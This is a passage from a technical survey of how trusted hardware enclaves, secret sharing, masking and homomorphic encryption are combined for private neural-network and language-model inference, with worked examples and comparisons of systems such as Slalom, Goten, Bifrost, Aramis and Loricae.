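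The advantage is much smaller when communication is fast and arithmetic is slow. On the fast network without GPUs, STAMP was only 1.1 to 2.3 times faster than the MPC systems, because the servers spent most of their time on matrix products. Whether Premise 1 holds therefore depends on the equipment as well as the protocol.

ResNet18 shows the limit of premise 3. The chip and its server exchange about 3 gigabytes over the bus connecting them, which carries 15 megabytes a second, so this takes about 200 of the 351 seconds. Traffic between the servers takes only 44 seconds, partly because the network in this test is faster than the bus, at 40 megabytes a second. Every value that needs a ReLU must cross the bus twice, so a faster processor in the chip would hardly help.

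A chip built into the main processor avoids the bottleneck. On the fast network, it would cut ResNet18's time from 310 seconds to 107.

Huang and colleagues did not build that version, however. Their hardware was partly real and partly hypothetical:

- **Measured:** the chip's software ran on an Arduino Due, a cheap circuit board with an 84 MHz processor of a type that some TPMs use. The servers had real P100 GPUs.
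- **Assumed:** the bus speed is that of a typical connection for such chips. The random numbers come from an additional encryption unit that produces 14 gigabytes a second, whereas a TPM can produce at most 3 megabytes a second.
- **Scaled:** the times for the built-in chip come from the Arduino's times, adjusted to a clock speed of 1 GHz and a connection of 16 gigabytes a second.

An ordinary TPM would therefore be much too slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that their chip would need 0.53 square millimetres of silicon, and they think existing security processors, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, could run STAMP with minimal changes. But they point out that Apple's is closed and that manufacturers tightly control the software on such processors. A hospital could not install STAMP on one without the manufacturer's help.

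The STAMP paper also compares its system with Goten, which combines an SGX enclave with untrusted GPUs. On the slow network, the version of STAMP with a separate chip was faster than Goten on five of the six neural networks that both ran. AlexNet, for example, took 2.5 seconds with STAMP and 9.1 with Goten. The exception was VGG16, which took 30.1 seconds with the separate chip and 25.7 with Goten, but would need 16.6 with the built-in chip.

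On the fast network, Goten beat STAMP with the separate chip on four of the six neural networks. On VGG16, Goten took 6.2 seconds, compared with 26.6 for STAMP with the separate chip and 13.1 with the built-in one. Huang and colleagues conclude that STAMP is faster in most cases, which is true on the slow network but not with the separate chip on the fast one. They attribute STAMP's lead on VGG16 with the built-in chip to lower traffic, 188 megabytes against Goten's 273. Goten's traffic figure is an estimate from formulas in its paper.

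An SGX enclave alone ran ResNet18 in about 8 seconds, much faster than any version of STAMP. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who fully trusts a TEE would do better to run the whole model inside it. The case for STAMP therefore depends on the claim that a small chip deserves more trust than an SGX enclave.

### Are small chips safer?

Many attacks on large TEEs don't work on a small security chip. The chip doesn't share its caches with other programs, so an attacker's software can't watch them. It executes instructions in order and doesn't guess ahead, which rules out speculative execution attacks. It has no external memory, so an attacker can't attach the interposers that TEE.fail and DDRop relied on. Someone who taps the chip's bus sees only numbers like the 845 and the new shares, which server C knows anyway.

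Small chips are also simpler. Huang and colleagues' software for the chip has about 13,000 lines of code, while their SGX experiment put about 216,000 lines inside the enclave, mostly PyTorch. Comparable open-source processors take fewer than 20,000 lines to describe. Less code leaves less room for mistakes, but line counts are an imperfect guide to security, since one mistake in a short program can be enough to compromise it.

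Researchers have broken such chips, too. Huang and colleagues cite attacks that recovered private keys from TPMs through timing measurements and power interruptions. Researchers have also broken smart cards by reverse engineering them, tapping their circuits with needles and causing errors with flashes of light. Huang and colleagues argue that the simpler design makes countermeasures cheaper and easier to apply. That seems right, but they tested on an Arduino, which is an ordinary microcontroller, so their results don't show how those countermeasures would affect STAMP's speed.

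They also say that physical attacks are not a major threat in data centres. This is less reassuring for MPC than for cloud computing, because in STAMP the potential attacker is one of the three organisations and owns the chip in its server. It can study that chip in a laboratory for as long as it likes, and a stolen key would help it read later computations.

### What a broken chip reveals

In the example above, an attacker inside C's chip would read the 225 and the 22 directly. Server B's chip never handles either number, but breaking it would be just as useful to server B. B holds the shares 439 and 497 and lacks only the 86, a purely random number that B's chip can compute because all three chips hold the same keys. Server A could not do the same with its own chip, because the share it lacks, 439, contains the result itself.

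A single compromised chip can therefore undo the protection for most of a batch, even if the three servers don't collude. The inputs and weights remain secret-shared, but the intermediate values reveal a lot about both, and enough pairs of a layer's inputs and outputs determine its weights.

Designs that use a TEE as a dealer avoid this direct exposure. Li and colleagues present this as the key difference between TAMI-MPC and earlier systems. A back door in a dealer's chip leaks only random numbers, whereas one in STAMP's chips could leak the values themselves.

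The difference is smaller if the attacker runs one of the servers, since they could then use a dealer's secrets to unmask the inputs too. In that case, the hospitals' choice between the two designs would depend more on which hardware is harder to break than on what data it was meant to have access to. A dealer still has the advantage that it could in principle erase its secrets before any input arrives, whereas STAMP's chips need their keys until the computation ends.

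### Later designs for Transformers

VIGOR-DFA, described in the previous section, avoids STAMP's slow bus because its trusted module sits beside the GPU's cache. Computing directly on readable values would be just as fast, but Xue and colleagues keep function secret sharing partly because it shortens the time that readable values stay in the module. They describe this as an extra precaution, not a formal guarantee.

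In their performance model of BERT-base, non-linear steps take only 3.4% of the time. Most of the overhead of protecting against malicious servers comes from the matrix products, which the GPU must compute on the data and on three sets of tags. So once a trusted module handles the non-linear steps well, improving it further would save little time. The extra hardware for malicious security would take up just 0.145 square millimetres, but only a GPU manufacturer could build it in.

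*Bifrost* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) replaces MPC with homomorphic encryption and needs only one server. A client sends its prompt to an attested enclave on the server's CPU. The enclave encrypts intermediate values under CKKS, and an untrusted GPU computes the linear layers on them without decrypting them. The enclave then decrypts the results, computes the non-linear steps, runs the control logic for attention and updates the KV cache.

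Bifrost's enclave also replaces bootstrapping, the very slow step in homomorphic encryption that restores a ciphertext's capacity for further computation. Each multiplication uses up some of this capacity, and the enclave restores it by decrypting the value and encrypting it again. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already proposed moving bootstrapping into a TEE in *Toward Scalable Fully Homomorphic Encryption Through Light Trusted Computing Assistance*.

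Bifrost's projected latency is 9.25 times lower for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 9.91 times lower for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion. These projections use the estimation method from *Euston* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that avoids interaction between the client and the server during inference.

A variant called Bifrost+ processes the whole prompt inside the CPU enclave and uses the encrypted GPU path only to generate the answer. In actual deployments, it cut the time to the first token by a factor of 14.6 to 45.8 on a small GPT-2 and 15.3 to 53.4 on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. This speedup probably comes more from the enclave than from the hybrid, because most of the time to the first token is spent processing the prompt, which Bifrost+ does without homomorphic encryption.

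Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, expect the field to move from TEEs to designs that add cryptography, and so need less trust in hardware, and then towards homomorphic encryption alone. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) already count 20 systems that run language models of up to 8 billion parameters, including the non-linear steps, entirely under CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme.

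Bifrost fits only partly into this progression, because it reduces trust in the GPU and its software but not in the CPU. An attacker who could read everything inside its enclave would get the prompts, the answers and the means to decrypt everything the GPU handles. Running the whole model in an enclave would expose no more to this attacker, and the earlier measurements of Llama 2 on CPUs suggest that this can be practical for small models. A confidential GPU would also be much faster than homomorphic encryption. Bifrost therefore makes most sense for someone who trusts the CPU's maker but whose GPU has no confidential mode, or has one they don't trust.

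## Masking data so that a TEE can use an untrusted GPU

Bifrost protects the data it sends to the GPU with homomorphic encryption, which greatly increases the GPU's computation. For linear steps, a random mask can hide the data with much less computation. The enclave adds the mask, an ordinary GPU multiplies the masked numbers by the weights, and the enclave subtracts the mask's effect from the result. The enclave computes the non-linear steps itself.

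Suppose a layer's weights *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the input is *x* = (4, 5), and all arithmetic is modulo 11:

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks the random mask *r* = (7, 9) and computes *W* × *r* = (23, 27), which is (1, 5).
2. The enclave adds the mask to the input, gets (11, 14), which is (0, 3), and sends this to the GPU.
3. The GPU multiplies it by *W* and returns (3, 9).
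4. The enclave subtracts (1, 5) and gets (2, 4). Multiplying *W* by *x* directly gives (13, 15), which is also (2, 4).

The GPU learns nothing from (0, 3), because each of the 121 possible inputs fits exactly one mask.

Masking the data is additive secret sharing, in which the GPU holds the share *x* + *r* and the enclave holds −*r*. If two servers, say in Munich and Rome, ran an MPC protocol, neither could know the other's input, and both would do similar amounts of work over a network. Here the enclave knows the input, and the GPU does most of the work in the same computer, so it is practical for them to exchange data at every layer.

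The non-collusion assumption also differs, because the enclave and the GPU belong to the same host and only the chip's isolation keeps the two shares apart. An attacker who could read everything inside the enclave would get the input, the output and every intermediate value, just as if the whole network ran there. If the attacker had also recorded the GPU's traffic, they could use the seed that generates the masks to recover earlier inputs too. Masking therefore removes the need to trust the GPU, but users still have to trust the CPU completely.

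### Slalom

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) was the first system to divide a neural network in this way, though for the opposite reason to STAMP. Non-linear steps take little computation on plaintext data, about 1.5% of the total for VGG16 on one processor thread, so the enclave can keep them and send the rest to the GPU.

An untrusted GPU might also return wrong answers. To catch these, Slalom uses a check that Freivalds published in 1977. The enclave picks a secret random vector, say *s* = (2, 5), and computes *s* × *W* = (4, 6) in advance. If the unmasked answer (2, 4) is right, then *s* times the answer must equal (4, 6) times the input, modulo 11. The first product is 4 + 20 = 24 and the second is 16 + 30 = 46, and both are 2 modulo 11. If the GPU had returned (3, 10), the enclave would have unmasked it to (2, 5). The first product would then have been 29, which is 7 modulo 11, and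 the check would have failed.

If the GPU has no access to *s*, a wrong answer passes this check with a probability of at most 1 in 11. Slalom uses much larger numbers and checks every layer twice. For a network with 50 layers, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer is below 1 in 22 billion.

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the check takes 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. The enclave can reuse *s* because it sends nothing computed from *s* to the GPU. It also no longer needs the weights, which reduced the memory for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36. This fits within the 128 megabytes that SGX protected at the time.

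The table shows how many times faster Slalom was than running everything in the enclave:

| Network | Checked only | Masked only | Masked and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 13.0 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet (adapted) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4 | – | 4.4–9.0 |

MobileNet gains least because its designers had already minimized the arithmetic in each layer. The masked ResNet figures come from a preliminary version that did all the necessary operations but used corrections that weren't properly constructed. The enclave ran on a single thread of a desktop processor, and VGG16 didn't fit in the enclave's protected memory, so Slalom's speedup over a modern server enclave would be smaller. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave, and Slalom recovered only part of that difference.

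These speedups also exclude the time spent on step 1. Computing *W* × *r* takes as long as computing *W* × *x*, and the enclave can't give it to the GPU without revealing the mask. Tramèr and Boneh suggest using Slalom for services whose requests arrive irregularly, because the enclave can prepare masks in quiet periods.

### Training with several servers

Slalom doesn't work for training because the weights change after every batch, which makes the prepared values of *W* × *r* useless. It also shows the weights to the GPU, whereas the owners of the training data may want to keep the model secret. *Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with three servers that must not collude, two of which have enclaves.

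Both enclaves hold the training data, the weights and the same random seeds. The third server's GPU acts as a dealer of Beaver triples. With the numbers from the earlier multiplication of 7 by 5 modulo 100, Goten works like this:

1. The third server's GPU derives the masks 12 and 30 from seeds, multiplies them and sends the result, 60, to both enclaves.
2. Each enclave subtracts the masks from 7 and 5 and gets 95 and 75. It gives these to its own GPU, together with one share of each number. Server A's GPU gets the shares 60 and 81, and server B's gets 47 and 24.
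3. A's GPU computes 60 × 75 + 95 × 81 = 12,195 and returns 95. B's GPU computes 47 × 75 + 95 × 24 − 95 × 75 = −1,320 and returns 80.
4. The enclaves add 60, 95 and 80 and get 235, or 35.

In ordinary MPC, the servers must exchange messages to find 95 and 75. Both of Goten's enclaves know the data, so each can compute these numbers alone, which helps cut traffic by about 75% compared with Beaver's original protocol. Every multiplication uses fresh masks, and GPUs do all the heavy computation needed to prepare them, so the masks don't run out.

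Goten ran VGG-11 6.84 times faster than enclaves without GPUs and 132.64 times faster than Falcon, the MPC protocol that STAMP later improved for its own tests. The result of STAMP's comparison with Goten, described earlier, depended on network speed. A two-server version of Goten has half the throughput.

Goten is faster than Falcon, but it depends on the enclave hardware being secure as well as on the servers not colluding, while Falcon depends only on non-collusion. In Goten, any two servers could combine what they hold to recover the private data. For example, Server A's GPU holds 95 and the third server knows 12, so together they can work out the 7. Someone who breaks into either enclave doesn't need a second server, because each enclave holds the training data and the model in readable form.

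### Why reused masks leak

Preparing masks is slow for language models. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports timings for LLaMA-3 8B on an SGX enclave with an A100 GPU. Computing the effect of a fresh mask on one large matrix took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than 2 seconds per token across 32 layers. With a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds.

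Preparing the masks in advance moves this work earlier but requires storage. Based on the dimensions of that matrix, the masks and their corrections for all layers take up about 2.4 megabytes per token, or 2.4 gigabytes for a thousand tokens.

One shortcut is to prepare a few masks, perhaps ten per layer, and mix them in new random proportions each time. The enclave mixes their corrections in the same proportions, so it doesn't have to multiply by the weights again. This cut the wait for the first token from 187 seconds to 3.61 seconds.

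The leak shows up even in the small example. Suppose the enclave stores only the mask (7, 9) and multiplies it by a new random number for every request. With the number 1, it sends the GPU (0, 3) as before. With 3, the mask becomes (10, 5) and the enclave sends (3, 10). Anyone who knows the stored mask can compute 9 times the first number minus 7 times the second, modulo 11. The mask cancels out whatever the random number was, so the result is 1 for both messages and for the input (4, 5). The messages therefore reveal an equation that the input satisfies, which leaves only 11 of the 121 possible inputs.

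LLaMA-3 8B's large matrix takes 14,336 numbers as input, so ten stored masks leave 14,326 independent equations of this kind. The attacker can find these equations from the masked versions of inputs it already knows, without stealing the stored masks.

Saini and colleagues used this weakness against two kinds of protection for models on other people's computers. In both cases, the enclave works perfectly, but the attacker controls the operating system and the GPU, can watch all traffic to and from the enclave, and knows the protocol.

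- **Secrecy of the weights.** TransLinkGuard shuffles a model's weights and keeps the order secret in the enclave. Saini and colleagues recovered the order, and with it the weights. For LLaMA-3 8B, this took about 6.2 minutes per layer on a single processor thread, so a whole model would take a few hours. For a 405-billion-parameter model, a layer took about 101 minutes. The attacker also had to submit inputs of its own choosing.
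- **Checks on the GPU's work.** Soter hides test inputs with known answers among the real ones, and it builds each test from the same ten stored inputs. The attacker could recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. TSQP, another system, uses the same kind of check.

The stolen LLaMA model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the enclave.

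Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulations of the two protocols, not the original software. For TransLinkGuard, they also assumed the shortcut, arguing that the design would be too slow for a large model without it. That seems a fair reading of their measurements, but a slow TransLinkGuard with fresh masks would resist this attack. Soter's published design does reuse ten stored inputs.

Simple repairs only slowed the attack. Mixing a random subset of the stored masks increased the number of samples the attacker needed, and storing more masks lengthened the attack in proportion. A 128-megabyte enclave could hold at most 56 masks per layer. Saini and colleagues call for new protocols that are fast without reusing secrets. The attack does not affect Slalom, which uses each mask once.

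### Proofs, and protection that has only passed tests

One-time masks provably keep data secret against any attack on the masked data, as long as the random number generator is sound. Several designs for language models give up part of this provable guarantee for speed or convenience.

*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) still uses each mask only once, but the mask is differentially private noise, which is large enough to blur the effect of changing one token. SpliTEE adds this noise to ordinary floating-point numbers. Slalom rounds all data and weights to whole numbers, which substantially changed the answers of the language models in the SpliTEE paper.

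Adding large noise reduces precision, because computers store only a limited number of digits. With four digits, 1.234 plus 5,000 becomes 5,001, and subtracting the 5,000 leaves 1. SpliTEE therefore has to limit the noise. It also keeps one matrix multiplication per layer in the enclave, because masking that step would require so much noise that the model's answers would change drastically.

Under the strictest guarantee that Batan Arachchige and colleagues describe for a whole prompt, an attacker who sees the masked data from one operation could tell apart two prompts that differ in one token at most 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But the enclave masks data several times in every layer, and again for each token of the answer. The researchers acknowledge that a full guarantee would have to count all of these operations and would require an overwhelming amount of noise. By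 their rule for adding up privacy losses, a hundred such operations would raise the 69% limit to nearly 100%.

The proof covers much less than the whole conversation, so the evidence for the rest comes from a test. A model trained to reconstruct prompts from unmasked intermediate values recovered nearly 80% of the tokens. When the values were masked with noise, it did about as well as guessing common words. This is good evidence that the noise protects against that kind of attack.

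*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, which gives each client its own confidential virtual machine and leaves the weights on the cloud company's GPU. The virtual machine must not see the weights, so it can't compute corrections itself. It sends the GPU a fixed set of vectors once, and the GPU returns them multiplied by the weights. For each token, the virtual machine mixes these vectors in new, secret proportions to make a mask.

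This looks very similar to the shortcut that Saini and colleagues broke, except that here the GPU has the stored vectors from the start. Talaria's argument that prompts stay secret assumes that masks can take any value. Its argument that the weights stay secret requires there to be fewer stored vectors than numbers in the data, because a client with a full set could solve for the weights. These two conditions contradict each other, so the argument about prompts doesn't seem to cover the protocol as described.

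In tests, Talaria reduced the share of tokens that an attacker could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34% on average. The three attacks tested try to recover text from any model's intermediate values, and none of them, as described, uses the known vectors.

*STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) shuffles the data instead of masking it. If the cloud swaps the columns of *W* from the first example, a user can send (5, 4) in place of (4, 5), and the result is still (13, 15). STIP shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix in orders the model's developer knows. The cloud then runs the shuffled model on shuffled data, including the non-linear steps, without stopping for corrections. Enclaves perform only four small operations, mainly so that a cloud company posing as a user can't copy the model.

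Guessing the order of a shuffled vector of 4,096 numbers is infeasible, but the cloud still sees the numbers themselves, and shuffling preserves other properties, such as the angles between vectors. Yuan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average statistical correlation between the original and shuffled data, which they call weaker than cryptographic secrecy. They also require that the developer and the cloud company don't collude. If the cloud posed as a user, it could learn the input order and read the data of every user whose data is shuffled the same way. To address this, they propose changing the orders regularly or running several differently shuffled copies of the model.

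Nobody reported a privacy incident in a three-month production test with a 70-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence of privacy, since a cloud company that reconstructed prompts would probably not report it.

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) protects only the weights. Shuffling reorders numbers without changing their values, so SLIM also blends them using Householder matrices, which act like mirror reflections. The transformed values pass through several layers before returning to the enclave, which avoids many transfers between the enclave and the GPU. The paper bases its claim of robust security on evaluations.

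*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) also aims to protect weights, on phones and other devices that customers own. The paper is unclear about which layers run in the enclave. The abstract puts the non-linear layers there, but a table puts activation functions on the GPU and most linear layers in the enclave. Values that pass between the enclave and the GPU get one-time masks, but the experiments only test an attacker who trains a copy of the model from its answers. SecureInfer slightly randomizes those answers, and the copy then matched 56.4% of the original's tokens. An attacker who watches the GPU would be a more relevant test of the masking.

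The table compares the speed of each design with what its claim of secrecy rests on:

| Design | What it hides | Reported speed | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Inputs | 4–11 times faster than the enclave alone | Proof |
| Goten | Training data and weights | 6.84 times faster than enclaves alone | Fresh masks and non-collusion |
| SpliTEE | Prompts | About twice as fast as TDX alone | Proof for single operations, tests for the rest |
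| Talaria | Prompts, answers and weights | Faster than giving each client a full model | Tests, and a proof that doesn't seem to fit |
| STIP | Prompts, answers and weights | 12% more delay than without protection | Limit on correlation, and tests |
| SLIM | Weights | Up to 13.8 times faster than earlier obfuscation | Tests |
| SecureInfer | Weights | 4.7 times faster than the enclave alone, 2.06 times slower than the GPU alone | One-time masks, tested only against copying from answers |

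SecureInfer's figures come from a model with four layers, so they may not hold for a full-sized one.

### When masking still pays

Running the whole model on a confidential GPU usually adds much less overhead than masking. In the tests described earlier, confidential GPUs lost 0% to 39% of their throughput when the model fitted in their memory. SpliTEE was on average 8.4 times slower than an unprotected GPU when running the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B.

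Most of SpliTEE's slowdown comes from dividing the work between two processors. Adding and removing the noise took only 8 to 9% more time than splitting the model without protection. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt, so there are no fixed weights for which to prepare a correction. SpliTEE computes these products in the enclave. TwinShield sends them to the GPU, along with softmax, which it protects by scaling and shuffling. Batan Arachchige and colleagues consider the softmax step open to algebraic attacks.

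They justify masking partly on the grounds that only one very expensive GPU has a confidential mode and that its memory may be unencrypted. This describes the H100, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory, and smaller cards such as the RTX Pro 6000 now have a confidential mode too.

Masking still makes sense for customers who own GPUs without a confidential mode, such as A100s, or who trust the CPU's maker but not the GPU's. They should first check whether a CPU alone is fast enough, since *Confidential LLM Inference* found CPU enclaves competitive on cost for small jobs. Slalom's check on the GPU's results works with any GPU and is useful even when the data isn't secret.

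The other common use is protecting a company's model on a customer's computer or phone, where confidential GPUs are rare. The likely attacker there owns the machine and can take as long as they like to open it. Saini and colleagues, like the designers of most of these systems, assume that nobody attacks the enclave physically. On a server with the memory that TEE.fail targeted, a customer with an interposer could try to extract the enclave's secrets directly, and fresh masks would not prevent this.

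## Enclaves trusted only for correctness, or only by some parties

In the masking designs, anyone who can read the CPU enclave's memory gets the user's data. Other designs depend less on the enclave. Some rely on it only to run the right program, and assume that its owner can read everything inside. In others, one party relies on the enclave for secrecy while another protects its data with cryptography. The rest spread secret shares over several enclaves, so a break-in at one reveals nothing.

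### Signing every message

A semi-honest MPC protocol already keeps the inputs secret from a party that reads everything on its own machine. What it lacks is protection against a party that sends wrong messages. An enclave can add this without keeping any data secret from its owner. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *CrypTFlow*, a system from Microsoft Research, turn this idea into a general method called Aramis:

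1. Each party loads the agreed protocol into its enclave. The enclave creates a signing key, and its attestation report contains the matching public key.
2. The parties exchange reports. Each enclave checks the other reports and compares their measurements with its own, since all the enclaves should run the same program.
3. Each party enters its input. The enclave writes it into a record of the computation, so the party can't change it later.
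4. For every message, the enclave picks the random numbers, computes the message from the record and signs it together with a round number.
5. The receiving enclave checks the signature before it uses the message, and stops if the check fails.

In the earlier multiplication, server B changed the product from 35 to 42 by sending 12 instead of 11. Under Aramis, B's enclave computes 11 and signs it. B's owner can still send 12, but has no valid signature for it, so A's enclave stops the computation.

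Server B can see all the inputs, random numbers and intermediate values in its enclave. This does no harm, because B would have them in the ordinary protocol too. An attacker who read everything inside the enclave would therefore learn only what B already knew.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this method makes any semi-honest protocol secure against malicious parties, and that the new protocol tolerates as many corrupt parties as the old one. A party can still enter a false input or stop halfway. They built Aramis on SGX and applied it to two protocols, a two-party one for Boolean circuits and their own three-server protocol for neural networks, Porthos:

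| Computation | Servers | Semi-honest | With Aramis | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two 32-bit numbers | 2 | 0.29 s | 0.37 s | 1.3 |
| Inner product of 100,000 bits | 2 | 2.1 s | 3.3 s | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 25.9 s | 75.4 s | 2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 (images) | 3 | 36.0 s | 112.9 s | 3.1 |

The slowdown stayed at about threefold for ResNets with 18 to 200 layers. Memory probably accounts for much of it. SGX protected at most 128 megabytes at the time, and ResNet-50 needed 1,100. Discarding values as soon as possible and processing layers in pieces cut this to 297 megabytes, but processing in pieces added communication rounds. A version of DenseNet-121 for detecting lung disease in chest X-rays took about as long as the DenseNet-121 in the table and lost no accuracy.

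Kumar and colleagues also compared Aramis with a purely cryptographic protocol that tolerates one malicious server out of three. Aramis was 10, 46, 44 and 15 times faster on four small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Part of that lead comes from Porthos, which, without any protection against cheating, was already 2.1 to 2.5 times faster than the same competitor on three small digit-recognition networks.

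Cryptographic checks have also improved since then. They slowed Mosformer by a factor of about 3 and Falcon+ by about 3.5, which is close to Aramis's slowdown on large networks. The comparison is rough because the systems and test machines differ, but for three servers with an honest majority, using enclaves this way no longer seems to save much time.

### If the signing key leaks

Aramis assumes that the owner can see everything except the signing key. If B's owner obtained this key, they could sign the 12 instead of the 11, and A's enclave would accept it. The hospitals would then have only the protection of the semi-honest protocol without knowing it, so results could be wrong and a cheater might learn more than the output. Theft of an attestation key would have the same effect, as described earlier.

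A signing key stolen after the other enclave has checked the signatures can't change the result or unmask any logged messages, whereas a seed stolen from one of the TEE dealers described earlier could expose the inputs even a year later.

In the SGX version, the program creates the signing key inside the same enclave whose other contents the owner may read. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loricae* that the key should be safer than the data because experts have written and audited the cryptographic libraries for enclaves, whereas ordinary programs leak easily through their memory accesses. They also argue that the software guarding the attestation key is not fundamentally different from other cryptographic software, so an enclave that can protect that key should also be able to protect others. They use the term "filmy enclave" for a TEE whose owner can read the data inside but not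 the keys.

Recent attacks weaken this argument. TEE.fail recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, one of these carefully written libraries, and SKYFALL recovered a disk-encryption key from a virtual machine. TEE.fail needs physical access to the server, but in MPC the suspected cheater often owns it.

### Genuine data in the wrong place

Li and colleagues also found that a cheater may not need the key, because correct code can still produce a wrong result if its owner feeds it the wrong stored data. Long computations are vulnerable to this because they have to store data outside the enclave.

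With Beaver triples, for example, the owner of enclave B could supply B's share of a different triple that the enclaves also made. B accepts the share because it carries B's own seal, but the share doesn't match A's, so the product is wrong.

Saved progress is another. In a long computation, each enclave regularly saves its state so that it can continue after a crash. Two cheating parties can exploit this in a protocol that uses new random numbers for every multiplication:

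1. All the parties finish a multiplication. One cheater saves the result, but the other crashes its own enclave before it can save.
2. The parties go back one step so that the crashed enclave can catch up. They repeat the multiplication with new random numbers, and the first cheater saves this result too.
3. The first cheater now has two saved results for the same step, both with valid seals. It restarts its enclave and loads the old one, which doesn't fit the other parties' shares.

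Loricae prevents both attacks by labeling each stored value with the identities of the participating enclaves and the value's position in the computation. An enclave loads a value only if its label matches the expected one. After a crash, the parties agree on which saved results to resume from, and they use a new session label for everything they save afterwards. In the second attack, the cheater's two saved results would carry different labels, and its enclave would accept only the newer one.

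Li and colleagues tested seven protocols on SGX machines, comparing each with its semi-honest version and with a cryptographic version that withstands malicious parties. On a fast network, the enclaves made the semi-honest protocols 2.2 times slower on small tasks and 1.7 times slower on larger ones, on average. On small tasks, Loricae was on average 1.2 times faster than the cryptographic versions for protocols that assume an honest majority, and 71 times faster for those that don't.

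This fits the comparison between Aramis and recent three-server systems. Enclaves help much more when two organisations compute without a third, since neither can count on an honest majority. They also help more as the group grows. In tests by Li and colleagues, cryptographic checks slowed a protocol 18-fold with three parties and 55-fold with nine, while the slowdown from enclaves stayed fairly stable. On a simulated long-distance link with a bandwidth of 5 megabytes a second and a delay of 40 milliseconds, waiting for the network took so long that the enclaves added almost nothing to the running time.

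Loricae can also use the enclaves' keys to generate oblivious transfers with almost no communication, which made preparing triples about 1.5 times faster. But both enclaves then share a key, and a receiver who extracted it could compute the message it isn't supposed to see. A leaked key would therefore expose the other party's secrets, as in SilentFlow, whereas in the basic version it only lets a party cheat.

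### An enclave that protects the model but not the client's data

For private prediction, *CHEX-MIX*, by Natarajan and Dai, protects the client's input and the owner's model in different ways. The client encrypts its input with homomorphic encryption and keeps the key. The owner puts the model in an enclave on a cloud server. The enclave computes the prediction on the encrypted input and returns an encrypted answer.

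Homomorphic encryption alone would keep the client's data just as private, but a company would have to run its own servers or show its weights to the cloud provider, because the server needs the model to compute on the client's data. With CHEX-MIX, the company can rent a public cloud machine without revealing its weights. The enclave also prevents a malicious cloud provider from running a different computation, which homomorphic encryption alone doesn't. The design protects against a malicious client as well as a malicious cloud, and doesn't assume that the parties won't collude.

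An attacker who could read everything inside the enclave would get the weights, but the client's data would still be encrypted. This is the reverse of Bifrost, where the enclave can decrypt the client's prompts. The division makes sense if the client is a hospital, because nobody can take back a leaked medical record, while a company can retrain a stolen model.

Protecting the client takes the full computing time of homomorphic encryption, and the enclave adds some overhead. Natarajan and Dai ran CHEX-MIX on a confidential machine in Azure. CHEX-MIX is probably practical only for fairly small models, because language models run so slowly under homomorphic encryption. A hospital that uses an open model gains nothing from the enclave's secrecy, though it might still want the guarantee that the cloud runs the right model.

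### Splitting a function by sensitivity

A protocol can also limit what an enclave sees by giving it only the less sensitive part of a computation. Liu and colleagues describe a 2016 design by Debayan Gupta and others that does this for two parties with SGX. The parties sort their inputs by sensitivity, use garbled circuits for the most sensitive ones and compute on the rest in the enclave. The design also converts values between the two forms so that one part can use results from the other.

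*A Hybrid Approach to Secure Function Evaluation Using SGX* (2019), by Choi, Tian and others, formally defines security for this kind of split. The protocol designer chooses which parts of a function run in the enclave. In two case studies, the resulting protocols were 38 times faster than ordinary garbled circuits.

An attacker who broke into the enclave would get the inputs that the parties had classed as less sensitive, plus any intermediate results that passed through it. These results can reveal the sensitive inputs they were computed from. Suppose the hospitals count their male patients in a garbled circuit because the counts are sensitive, then send the total to the enclave for a seemingly harmless percentage calculation. If Munich can read the enclave, it can subtract its own count from the total to get Rome's.

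Wu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Trust Multi-party Computation with Trusted Execution Environment*, consider the 2019 design insecure whenever the input of one part depends on the output of the previous part. This includes neural networks, where each layer works on the output of the layer before it. Choi and his co-authors acknowledged that a badly chosen split would leak information, so the safety of the design depends on the person who makes the split.

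### Choosing how far to trust each server

Wu and colleagues proposed HybrTC, a system for queries that join tables from several organisations. The client decides separately for each server whether to trust its enclave completely or only partly. The client expects a partly trusted enclave, much like a filmy enclave, to protect keys but not other data. The servers never send each other readable records.

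One of their examples is a government that asks several banks what each of its departments spent in 2020. Suppose there are two banks, A and B. Health spent 30 million through A and 12 million through B, Schools spent 20 million through A, and Roads spent 5 million through B. The government wants the totals for departments with accounts at both banks. It trusts A's enclave completely and B's partly.

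1. The government creates two kinds of keys. A scrambling key turns every word into a random-looking code, always the same one for the same word. A pair of Paillier keys lets anyone add up encrypted numbers, but only the government can decrypt them. Both banks' enclaves get the scrambling key and the public Paillier key.
2. The government sends the year 2020 to A's enclave over an encrypted channel. It sends B's enclave only the code for 2020.
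3. A's enclave marks the rows for 2020, shuffles the table and keeps the marked rows. B's enclave turns its years into codes, shuffles the rows and keeps the ones whose code matches. The shuffle prevents the banks from seeing which of their rows matched.
4. Both enclaves replace the department names with codes and encrypt the amounts before releasing the rows to their banks.
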